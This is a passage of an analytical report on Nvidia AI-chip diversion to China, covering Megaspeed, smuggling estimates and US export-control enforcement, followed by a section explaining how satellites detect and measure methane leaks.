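Repairs alone are unlikely to account for more than a third of a company's chips. Late arrivals also look less likely if shipments stopped in July, though this depends on when Nvidia made its count. The counting methods may also differ, because Nvidia has sometimes counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs. However, $4.6 billion for 136,000 GPUs is about $34,000 each, close to the normal price of a whole chip.

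Satellite images can't easily settle the question. At roughly 2,000 watts per chip, 136,000 chips would need about 270 MW of IT power and 86,000 would need about 170 MW. Analysts could see a difference that large in the cooling equipment of a single campus. But Megaspeed keeps servers in other companies' data centers, where the cooling equipment may also serve other customers' machines.

Matching serial numbers on the import documents to the chips in the racks would be a much better test. In November 2026 Megaspeed said an American law firm would inventory all its GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The United States added Megaspeed to the Entity List that month, citing a risk of diversion. The company denies wrongdoing, and Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that nobody has established that it diverted chips.

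### Smuggling and remote use

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without bringing them into China. It can rent a data center in Malaysia, send its data there and bring back the finished model. Current rules generally allow this, with restrictions on certain customers and purposes. The Times reported that Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely.

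Early reports often conflated chip purchases with smuggling. The title of Shilov's Tom's Hardware article, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*, applied the word "smuggle" to all of Megaspeed's purchases. The Times had established the purchases, but not that $2 billion of chips had gone to China. Shilov was more careful in the article itself, writing that the company had allegedly made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them.

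In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models there. Fortune (2025) described this as possibly "circumventing" the export curbs, and Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into the report. But in that account the chips stayed in Malaysia, and only the data and the finished models crossed the Chinese border.

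The distinction also affects which total researchers should add chips to. Smuggled chips add to the stock in China, while rented ones add to the computing that Chinese developers can use. If Megaspeed's 86,000 cataloged GPUs all served Chinese customers, they would count only toward the computing available to Chinese developers. The other 50,000 might count toward that total, the stock in China, or neither.

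### Chinese-owned buyers in California

In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* looked at who owned companies on the American side of the trade. Its reporters used corporate filings and court records, and C4ADS examined ownership data for them. CBS News reported that one of the two companies, Aivres, had been called Inspur, like its parent, until the United States blacklisted firms in the Inspur group.

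The other was RiCloud AI, a data-center company in San Jose whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen. RiCloud AI became an Nvidia partner ten weeks after its incorporation and later gained "preferred" status, which brings priority access to chips. In 2026 it agreed to a $120 million deal to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to a company in Taiwan known mainly for selling whisky. At eight chips per server, that would be 2,400 chips.

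This is strong evidence of Chinese ownership but not of diversion. The US government hasn't accused RiCloud AI or Yuxing of wrongdoing, and a whisky importer can move into a different business. The Times' newer analysis of Aivres, cited by CBS News, found at least $5.6 billion of exports to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of that was for computers with Blackwell chips. They went to Megaspeed and another company in Malaysia, Aolani, which provided cloud services to the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance, an arrangement consistent with remote use. Nvidia told the Times that it sells only to well-known partners that help it follow the export rules, according to Asia Times.

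The CBS investigation also exposed a problem with using Nvidia's accounts to look for smuggling. Grunewald and Fist had treated Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue as a sign of diversion, because Southeast Asia has few AI companies. But Nvidia reported sales by the customer's billing address at the time, so the figure didn't show where the chips went. Nvidia later switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, which added $7.9 billion to the 2024 sales it attributed to China. That figure doesn't measure diversion either, because some of Nvidia's products don't need an export license.

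### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023, they had estimated only a 50% chance that a determined smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips the next year.

Their main calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year. They assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, based on news reports and their own search, and between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller. The extremes are very far apart:

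38 × 204 ≈ 7,800 chips

150 × 12,000 = 1.8 million chips

Taking the geometric midpoint of each range gives about 75 sellers with 1,565 chips each, or 117,000 chips in total. The full model also includes a one-in-five chance that cloud companies bought chips in bulk and passed some on to China.

Epoch AI extended the count through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's total computing capacity at the median, and most of it at the top of the range. The estimate averages two calculations, one based on chips that left legal supply chains and the other on sales inside China. It does not include remote use.

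The first calculation starts with public allegations covering about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that. Prosecutors' claims about servers made by Supermicro account for 141,000, and the Megaspeed gap for 111,000. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also discounts reports by about 20% for inaccuracy and assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all diversion. With the middle of each range, a simplified version gives:

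(141,000 × 75%) + (111,000 × 50%) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 80% ÷ 25% ≈ 611,000 H100e

The full model gives a median of about 530,000. The estimate depends most on the detection rate. At 10%, the simplified estimate rises to 1.5 million, and at 80% it falls to 191,000. Epoch AI based its 25% rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling. It gives the top of its range for the detection rate as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

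Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies uncertainty about individual cases. The simplified estimate would fall to about 434,000 H100e if Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse, and rise to about 790,000 if all of them had gone to China.

The second calculation follows Grunewald and Fist's method and gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It also draws on a Financial Times investigation that found at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months of 2025. The newspaper cited sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge, according to Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025). Averaging the two calculations makes the final interval narrower than the second calculation's. This narrowing is reasonable if their errors are independent, but both use some of the same news reports.

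The published totals look further apart than they are, because they cover different periods and use different units:

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | H100e in 2024 | H100e through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS figure | Uses CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

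For 2024, the medians differ by only 24% in number of chips. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch AI assumes more of the newer, faster models in both years. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, and Grunewald and Fist commented on Epoch AI's work.

A newer check uses customs statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about $31,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would amount to roughly 100,000 chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. Two countries' records can also differ because goods pass through a third port or are classified differently by customs officers, and not every server contains AI chips.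 The estimate covers only one route, so even if it is too high for Malaysia, the total reaching China could be far larger.

Nobody has found the buildings that hold most of these chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled by the end of 2025. At 1,500 watts each, they would need around 700 MW of IT power, about four times as much as Huawei's Horinger site. A single campus of that size would be hard to miss in satellite images. But dealers told reporters that customers often order 200 to 300 chips at a time. At the same wattage, 300 chips need less than half a megawatt, which would hardly stand out at an ordinary data center.

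## Judging whether reporting on chip diversion led to enforcement

When a government acts against a company that reporters have written about, the reporting did not necessarily prompt the action. Officials may have started investigating long before, and the reporters may have learned about the company from them. The New York Times' October 2025 article on Megaspeed, for example, was partly about the government's own investigation.

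Three questions help to test a claim of influence:

1. **Did the report come before the official inquiry?** A report can't have started an inquiry that was already open, though it may have sped it up. The date to compare is when the inquiry opened, because charges can follow years later.
2. **Did officials cite the report?** If they did, they at least knew about it. Silence tells us less, since agencies rarely explain where they get their leads.
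3. **What else could explain the step?** Officials also act on tips, intelligence, political pressure and trade policy.

The table applies these questions to the main cases.

| Step | What came first | Did those responsible cite reporting? | Other explanations | Likely influence of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inquiry into Megaspeed, 2024 | The inquiry, by at least a year | No, Commerce credits its own monitoring | None needed | Did not start it |
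| Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed, June 2025 | Nvidia's decision, by four months | No | Commerce had asked for sales records a month earlier | Little or none |
| US agencies describe the Megaspeed inquiry, November 2026 | Reporting | Yes | Criticism from Congress | Strong |
| Megaspeed added to the Entity List, November 2026 | Reporting, by 13 months | The stated reason is diversion risk | A scandal at Nvidia, pressure inside the government | Probably affected the timing |
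| Singapore fraud case, 2025 | Unclear | No, the government credits an anonymous tip | The tip | No direct sign |
| Supermicro indictment, March 2026 | General reports of smuggling came first | Unclear | Ordinary investigative work | Unknown |
| Keelung indictment, Taiwan | Unclear | Unclear | Ordinary investigative work | Unknown |
| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Reporting on remote use | The stated reason is diversion risk | Officials already knew about the gap | Contributed at most |
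| Nvidia's internal investigation, November 2026 | Reporting | Yes | Government pressure | Strong |

### Megaspeed

*The Megaspeed Investigation* (Legal 500, 2026), by the law firm DTL, gives the timeline that the Commerce and Justice Departments published on November 16, 2026. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. It requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

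All of this happened before the Times' article. The timeline comes from the government, which had a reason to stress its early work because critics were then accusing it of moving too slowly. But the September 2024 inspection, which the Times reported from its own sources, supports the claim that officials were looking at Megaspeed that year.

In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). Cotton's description of its origins and chip purchases closely matches what the Times reported that month, so he probably drew on the article. But Commerce had already begun investigating the company in 2024.

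Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which requires its suppliers to get a license, on November 23, 2026. That was 13 months after the Times' article and 11 months after Bloomberg reported the gap in Megaspeed's chip count. Both articles gave detailed findings from trade records.

The situation changed in November 2026, when news outlets reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then publicly complained that Commerce hadn't listed Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). According to Freedom Bunker, he claimed that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing "for months." Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have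 forced Commerce to decide within 30 days. Commerce listed Megaspeed three days after he promoted the bill on social media.

The scandal therefore probably affected when Commerce acted. The work on shipping records and company ownership is much harder to credit, because it had been public for a year. The new reporting also drew on information that outsiders can't get from customs data. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* relays a CNN report that intelligence intercepts had pointed to the affair.

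Commerce may also have delayed for reasons unrelated to Megaspeed. It had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the government had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, among others. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* describes 80 additions on a single day in March 2025, including six subsidiaries of the Chinese server maker Inspur.

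The reporting most clearly affected what the government disclosed. The two departments don't normally comment on open investigations, but according to Legal 500, they said they were making an exception partly to correct inaccurate information in public reporting. Without that coverage, outsiders probably wouldn't have the official dates used here.

### What the listing changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, listed seven companies in all. The seven include Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and a Singapore unit of Alibaba, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips.

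Commerce can make a listing of this kind because it judges that there is a risk of diversion, without proving that anyone broke the law. The departments' joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations in server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. HeadTopics also carries a headline about Indonesian police finding empty server racks in a raid on a Megaspeed subsidiary. Empty racks could mean that someone had moved the servers or that nobody had ever installed them.

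The spying allegation is also unproven. China denies it, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators hadn't reached a conclusion. None of these allegations explains the gap in Megaspeed's chip count, because a personal relationship with a supplier's chief executive doesn't show where servers went.

The listing's practical effect is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that Commerce had left out "Footnote 4," a label that extends a listing to foreign-made goods containing American technology. He argued that the listing would therefore do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia's AI chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Gulf News' *Megaspeed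 hit with US trade ban* reports that a BIS spokesperson, Thomas Wackman, also rejected McGuire's reading.

McGuire's objection seems weaker for advanced chips than for less powerful ones. The listing also makes refusal the default for license applications, which is stricter than case-by-case review. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing would mainly affect purchases from other suppliers.

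### Prosecutions in Singapore, the United States and Taiwan

Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The government said the case began with an anonymous tip. The tipster may have been reacting to news coverage, since many stories at the time raised questions about how DeepSeek had obtained its chips, but there is no direct evidence of this. An employee or a business rival could have known about the servers without reading the news.

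In the largest American case, prosecutors brought an indictment in March 2026 over about $2.5 billion of servers made by Supermicro. One defendant, Sun, pleaded guilty in October, while Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, pleaded not guilty. Sun's plea doesn't establish the case against Liaw or show that all the servers reached China.

Reuters reported on the general problem two years before the indictment, when it found restricted chips in Chinese tenders, but that isn't enough to show that the reporting influenced the case. Investigators would have needed a lead to these particular people or companies, and a list of Chinese buyers doesn't necessarily provide one.

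Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have also brought an indictment. An indictment comes near the end of an investigation, so a news story published before the indictment may still have appeared after the investigation began.

According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, US prosecutors have charged a total of 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. This shows that enforcement was active before the scandal, but not how each case began or how many of the defendants are guilty. The departments also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in penalties over the previous administration, but that figure covers all export-control cases, and a few very large penalties could account for much of the increase.

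### The rule on remote access

On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, which they rent in data centers in other countries. The rule took effect three days later, before public comment, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

The first of the rule's two main parts for chip buyers now requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even when no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on what it shipped, how much and to whom. A Microsoft data center in Malaysia can therefore still receive chips without a license, but a Malaysian cloud company can't. BIS will decide applications case by case. According to National Law Review (2026), it will consider how well each country's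 export controls work and how far the country cooperates with American enforcement.

The second part applies worldwide. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies based in China, in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 8 bits:

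1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the limit sooner, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026):

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

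This is a low limit. If Megaspeed's 86,000 cataloged GPUs were all H100s serving Chinese customers, their combined TPP would be more than 100 times the limit. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice the limit.

The limit is also too low for outsiders to enforce with satellite images. With the overheads that Epoch AI assumes for H100 servers, 758 chips need very little power:

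758 × 1,452 W ≈ 1.1 MW of IT power

In a large data center, that much equipment would hardly affect the number of cooling machines. The owner could also switch the equipment from a Malaysian customer to a Chinese one without moving anything. BIS has instead made suppliers responsible for checking. They must get information about how the data center screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center doesn't provide enough, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before the sale.

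Companies can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS counts together data centers that share work over a network. The rule also covers later changes of use. Operators of existing data centers that provide a significant amount of computing to the covered companies have 90 days to get a license to continue. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that rank social media posts, are exempt. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that this exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported.

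BIS also claims that some of this remote access was already illegal. Since 2023 its rules have restricted exports "for an entity" based in China, and it now interprets this to include chips in a third country if a Chinese company has remote use of more than half of their computing capacity. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS is telling companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The interpretation is contestable because, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service didn't fall under its export regulations. Arrangements that reporters described as legal in 2025 could therefore lead to enforcement now, without any new facts about the chips.

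### Did reporting lead to the rule?

BIS's stated reason for choosing the five countries is Lutnick's determination that they present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A&O Shearman says BIS is responding to concerns that chips are reaching China and other restricted destinations without authorization. Officials could have formed those concerns from intelligence, license records, trade statistics or the press. The stated reason doesn't identify where the concerns came from, or give a number of diverted chips to compare with outside estimates.

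The Wall Street Journal and the Times described remote use in 2025, before BIS restricted it. According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Lutnick on November 15, 2026, citing reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad. BIS released the rule restricting remote use the next day.

But Cantwell's letter can't have produced a 132-page rule overnight. Officials also knew about the problem much earlier. Before the rule, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority over rented computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says people in the industry generally expected some of the changes.

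BIS described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it. News coverage may have helped the side that wanted stricter controls, especially in the week of the Nvidia scandal, but neither side probably learned anything new from it about remote access.

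### Malaysia's disclosure requirement

Malaysia has announced that data centers will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The two figures together would be more useful than either one alone. Suppose a data center reports importing 10,000 chips that each need about 2,000 watts of IT power:

10,000 × 2,000 W = 20 MW of IT power

If the site ran at 60–80% of capacity, as Epoch AI estimates for large AI data centers, its computing equipment would draw 12 to 16 MW. A reading of 5 MW would suggest that many of the chips were idle, not yet installed or somewhere else. Inspectors could then visit the site and count the chips.

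The requirement could help in a case like Megaspeed's, where the question is whether imported chips are still in the country. It wouldn't show whether customers in China were using the chips remotely, because a chip draws the same power wherever its user is. It would be far more useful to outside trackers if Malaysia published the figures for each site. The announcement isn't clear evidence that press reports changed Malaysia's policy, because the country has other reasons to want the information. Data centers need large amounts of electricity, and the United States was pressing Malaysia over diversion.

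### Nvidia's response

Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 came after an official request and before the Times' article, so it is a better example of the effect of a government inquiry than of public exposure.

Exposure had a much more visible effect in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, after the reports of his affairs. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, said on an earnings call that the board did not intend to bring him back, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president, effective immediately*. On November 23 the board voted unanimously to reinstate him as chief executive, president and a board member. The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, a Reuters report, and CBS News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* both confirm this. Articles that call him the "former" chief executive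 mostly date from the 11 days in between.

Nvidia's board also set up a committee of independent directors to monitor trade compliance and national security risks, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer, a new post. Nvidia is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*. This investigation is directly linked to news coverage because the reports are its subject.

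It's less clear whether the changes will catch more diverted chips. A board committee can ask better questions, but someone still has to locate the servers. Bessent asked whether Nvidia had really known its customer and made a serious effort to prevent leakage. The changes Nvidia has announced don't include matching the serial numbers of the chips it sold with those of the chips in data centers.

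### When the government relaxed its controls

During the same period, the United States made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China. The White House restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, but in July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licenses for them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light*. Bloomberg published its investigation of planned data centers in Xinjiang that month.

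The change for the H200 was more important because that chip is much faster. On December 8, 2025, less than two months after the Times' article on Megaspeed, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review on January 15, 2026. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that the chips would presumably have to pass through the United States for testing first and incur a 25% tariff on entry.

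By May 2026, Commerce had approved almost 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, though few if any had shipped. If companies had delivered them all, legal sales would have added more to China's chip stock than smuggling through 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips.

A government can consistently allow some sales and still prosecute people who evade the rules. Licensed sales at least give it a record of the buyer, and a tariff gives it revenue. But these decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that reports of smuggling steadily pushed the United States toward stricter controls. Officials were also weighing other interests. Huang had lobbied Trump to lift the H20 restrictions. He and other technology executives argued that the restrictions hurt American companies and could push other countries toward Chinese technology. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls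 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) finds that in 2025 and early 2026 the government increasingly used export controls for foreign policy rather than mainly for national security.

The order of events alone doesn't show that Huang's lobbying led to the H20 decision, just as it doesn't show that reporting led to enforcement. He lobbied before the decision, and his arguments matched the new policy, but the government was also negotiating with China over trade.

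In its November 2026 rule, BIS kept case-by-case review for certain less powerful chips going to China but made exports to Malaysia and Singapore harder. A Chinese company could therefore still apply to buy some American chips directly, even as BIS restricted its access to the same kinds of chips in a rented data center abroad.

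## How satellites measure methane leaks and how well they do it

Satellites can detect a methane leak, unlike a smuggled chip, because methane absorbs sunlight at known infrared wavelengths. Sunlight passes down through the air, reflects off the ground and travels back up to the satellite, so less light at those wavelengths arrives from places with extra methane.

### From missing light to kilograms an hour

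Analysts turn the missing light into a leak rate in four steps:

1. Measure how much light is missing. The free Sentinel-2 images have two useful infrared bands, and methane absorbs more light in one than in the other, so analysts compare the two. More specialized instruments split the light into many narrow bands and look for methane's own pattern of absorption.
2. Convert the missing light into the mass of extra methane above each pixel.
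3. Outline the plume and add up the extra methane inside it.
4. Use the wind speed to work out how quickly the source must be replacing the gas that blows away.

Suppose a plume covers 400 pixels, each 30 meters by 30 meters, with an average of 0.3 grams of extra methane above each square meter, only about 3% more than normal.

400 × 900 m² × 0.3 g/m² = 108 kg of extra methane

Analysts commonly take the square root of the plume's area as its length, which gives 600 meters here. They also need the speed at which the plume moves. Kayrros and several other teams estimate it from the wind speed 10 meters above the ground, with a formula that appears in *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*, a study led by Stanford University. For a wind of 3 meters per second:

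0.34 × 3 + 0.44 = 1.46 meters per second

600 m ÷ 1.46 m/s ≈ 411 seconds for the gas to cross the plume

108 kg ÷ 411 s × 3,600 s per hour ≈ 946 kg/h

If the wind was really 4 meters per second, the leak rate calculated from the same image would be about 1,170 kg/h. Analysts rarely have a wind gauge at the leak, so they use wind speeds from weather models. In the Stanford study, the teams' wind speeds agreed only weakly to moderately with measurements at the site.

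### Wide views and close-ups

No satellite combines wide coverage with high sensitivity. TROPOMI, an instrument on the European satellite Sentinel-5P, covers the whole world every day, but its pixels are several kilometers across, so it can show that a gas field or a city is emitting a lot of methane but usually not which tank or pipe is responsible. Instruments with small pixels can find a single source, but many have to be pointed at it.

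| Instrument | Pixel size | Coverage | Approximate size of the smallest leaks it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | About 5.5 × 7 km | Whole world, daily | 10,000 kg/h |
| Sentinel-2 | 20 m | Most land, in strips 290 km wide | 1,000–5,000 kg/h |
| Tanager-1 (Carbon Mapper) | 30 m | Chosen areas, about 20 km wide | Misses more leaks below 200–400 kg/h |
| GHGSat | 25 m | Chosen sites, about 12 km wide | 100–200 kg/h |

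Cusworth, a scientist at Carbon Mapper, similarly says that wide-area instruments can be used to check a country's reported emissions, while high-resolution ones help companies find and repair leaks.

GHGSat has sixteen satellites, and at least one passed over Stanford's test site every day or two. Carbon Mapper's Tanager-1 can photograph up to 250,000 square kilometers a day, and Carbon Mapper publishes its data after 30 days. Kayrros mostly uses public satellites, and its analysts outline each plume by hand.

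MethaneSAT was a satellite project of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American nonprofit, to measure methane precisely across whole regions. The satellite launched in 2024 and failed in June 2025. MethaneSAT's own review of 2025 reports more than 180 published scenes. It also reports that emissions intensity in the Texas part of the Permian Basin, the world's largest oil and gas field, was more than twice that in the New Mexico part. Stanford's team released gas 12 times in 2025 to test the satellite, but MethaneSAT submitted no results, and the researchers don't know why. An aircraft version of the instrument had done well in an earlier blind test, but no one tested the satellite's own estimates that way.

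### Stanford's blind tests

In Stanford's controlled-release tests, the teams that analyze the images know where the site is, but not whether any gas came out as the satellite passed over, or how much. After they submit their estimates, they receive wind measurements from the site and may submit a second set of estimates. They learn the true rates only after that.

*Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2023) describes the first such test of satellites, which the team ran in the Arizona desert in 2021. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a repeat in 2022 with more satellites and smaller releases. The table leaves out passes with no usable image. When several teams analyzed the same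 image, it counts each team's reading separately.

| | 2021 test | 2022 test |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite systems | 5 | 9 |
| Analysis teams | 5 | 6 |
| Largest release | 7,200 kg/h | 1,480 kg/h |
| Readings that detected a release | 32 of 36 | 46 of 87 |
| Smallest release detected | 197 kg/h (GHGSat) | 33 kg/h (WorldView-3) |
| False alarms when there was nothing to find | 0 of 3 | 0 of 34 |
| Size estimates within 50% of the true rate | 75% | 55% |
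| Teams' 95% ranges that contained the true rate | 88% | 70% |

Most of the misses in 2022 came from Sentinel-2 and the American Landsat satellites, which can't reliably detect releases of that size, so the lower detection rate that year doesn't mean that satellites got worse. One company, Maxar, found after the test that an error in its reference data had probably inflated its estimates by a factor of 2.3. Excluding Maxar's estimates, 63% were within 50% of the true rate.

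The lack of false alarms in 2021 is weak evidence because the researchers withheld gas during only one satellite pass, which three teams analyzed. The 2022 result is stronger evidence, but the teams still knew exactly where to look. Some images contained false signals as strong as the real plume, including over a pond and a highway. An analyst searching an unfamiliar oil field might have reported some of these signals as leaks.

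The newest test ran throughout 2025, with 12 satellite systems and 15 teams. Its equipment could release up to about 1,250 kg/h, and about a third of the trials released no gas. The results varied widely:

| Team and satellite | Releases found | False alarms when there was no gas |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon Mapper, Tanager-1 | 31 of 31 | 0 of 5 |
| GHGSat, its own satellites | 47 of 51 | 1 of 9 |
| Kayrros, EnMAP (German) | 29 of 35 | 0 of 4 |
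| Kayrros, Sentinel-2 | 12 of 69 | 0 of 62 |
| UN observatory that runs MARS, Sentinel-2 | 1 of 63 | 0 of 59 |
| Orbio Earth, Sentinel-2 | 38 of 50 | 23 of 42 |

Kayrros and Orbio Earth, a German company, used images from the same satellites. Kayrros missed most of the releases but raised no false alarms, while Orbio Earth found most of them but also reported gas in more than half of the blank trials. Across all teams, methods that used AI raised false alarms in 58 of 302 blank scenes (19%), compared with 13 of 317 (4%) for other methods. The difference was clear only for Sentinel-2 and Landsat, whose images contain the least information about methane.

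The year-long test also compared the estimated sizes with the true ones. On average, according to lines that the researchers fitted to the results, a true leak of 500 kg/h would look like this:

GHGSat: 0.83 × 500 + 38.5 ≈ 454 kg/h

Carbon Mapper: 0.94 × 500 + 84.9 ≈ 555 kg/h

Both are within about 11% of the true rate, but single estimates can be much further off.

These Stanford-led tests took place in a sunny desert with little other equipment nearby. *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* (McManemin, Juéry and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of eight commercial systems, including satellites, drones and ground sensors, at a site in France owned by the oil company TotalEnergies.

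Controlled releases have stayed below 10,000 kg/h for safety and cost reasons, which is too small for TROPOMI to detect. *Coordinated satellite, aircraft, and ground-based observations of a large transient methane release* (He, Varon and colleagues, 2026) instead used a planned release from a gas pipeline in New Mexico. The operator calculated that 506 metric tons of methane had escaped. Estimates from nine satellites, including TROPOMI, were 17% to 39% lower, perhaps because the satellites couldn't detect the weaker flow near the end. The operator's figure was also an estimate, and the test wasn't described as blind.

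### What satellites miss

Small leaks can add up to a large share of emissions. In the New Mexico part of the Permian Basin, Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues estimate that satellites able to detect every leak above 1,000 kg/h would find at most 20% of the methane from well sites. A threshold of 200 kg/h would raise that to 62%, and 30 kg/h to 83%. In regions with fewer very large leaks, satellites would find a much smaller share.

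Clouds block the infrared light. Even in Arizona, GHGSat lost 42 of its 107 passes to cloud in 2025. The instruments in these tests also need reflected sunlight, so they can't measure leaks at night. Water is dark at these wavelengths, so leaks from offshore platforms are difficult to measure, although researchers have used EnMAP to detect ones of 1,000 kg/h or more.

Short releases can begin and end between two passes. Weather satellites that stay above the same part of the Earth can take an image every few minutes, or even every few seconds, but they only detect enormous leaks. In New Mexico they followed the pipeline release as it happened, and He and colleagues calculated that one of its two vents peaked at about 500 metric tons an hour. Anyone who treated that peak as a constant rate would get an absurd yearly total:

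500 metric tons × 8,760 hours ≈ 4.4 million metric tons

The real release was over within hours and totaled about 506 metric tons.

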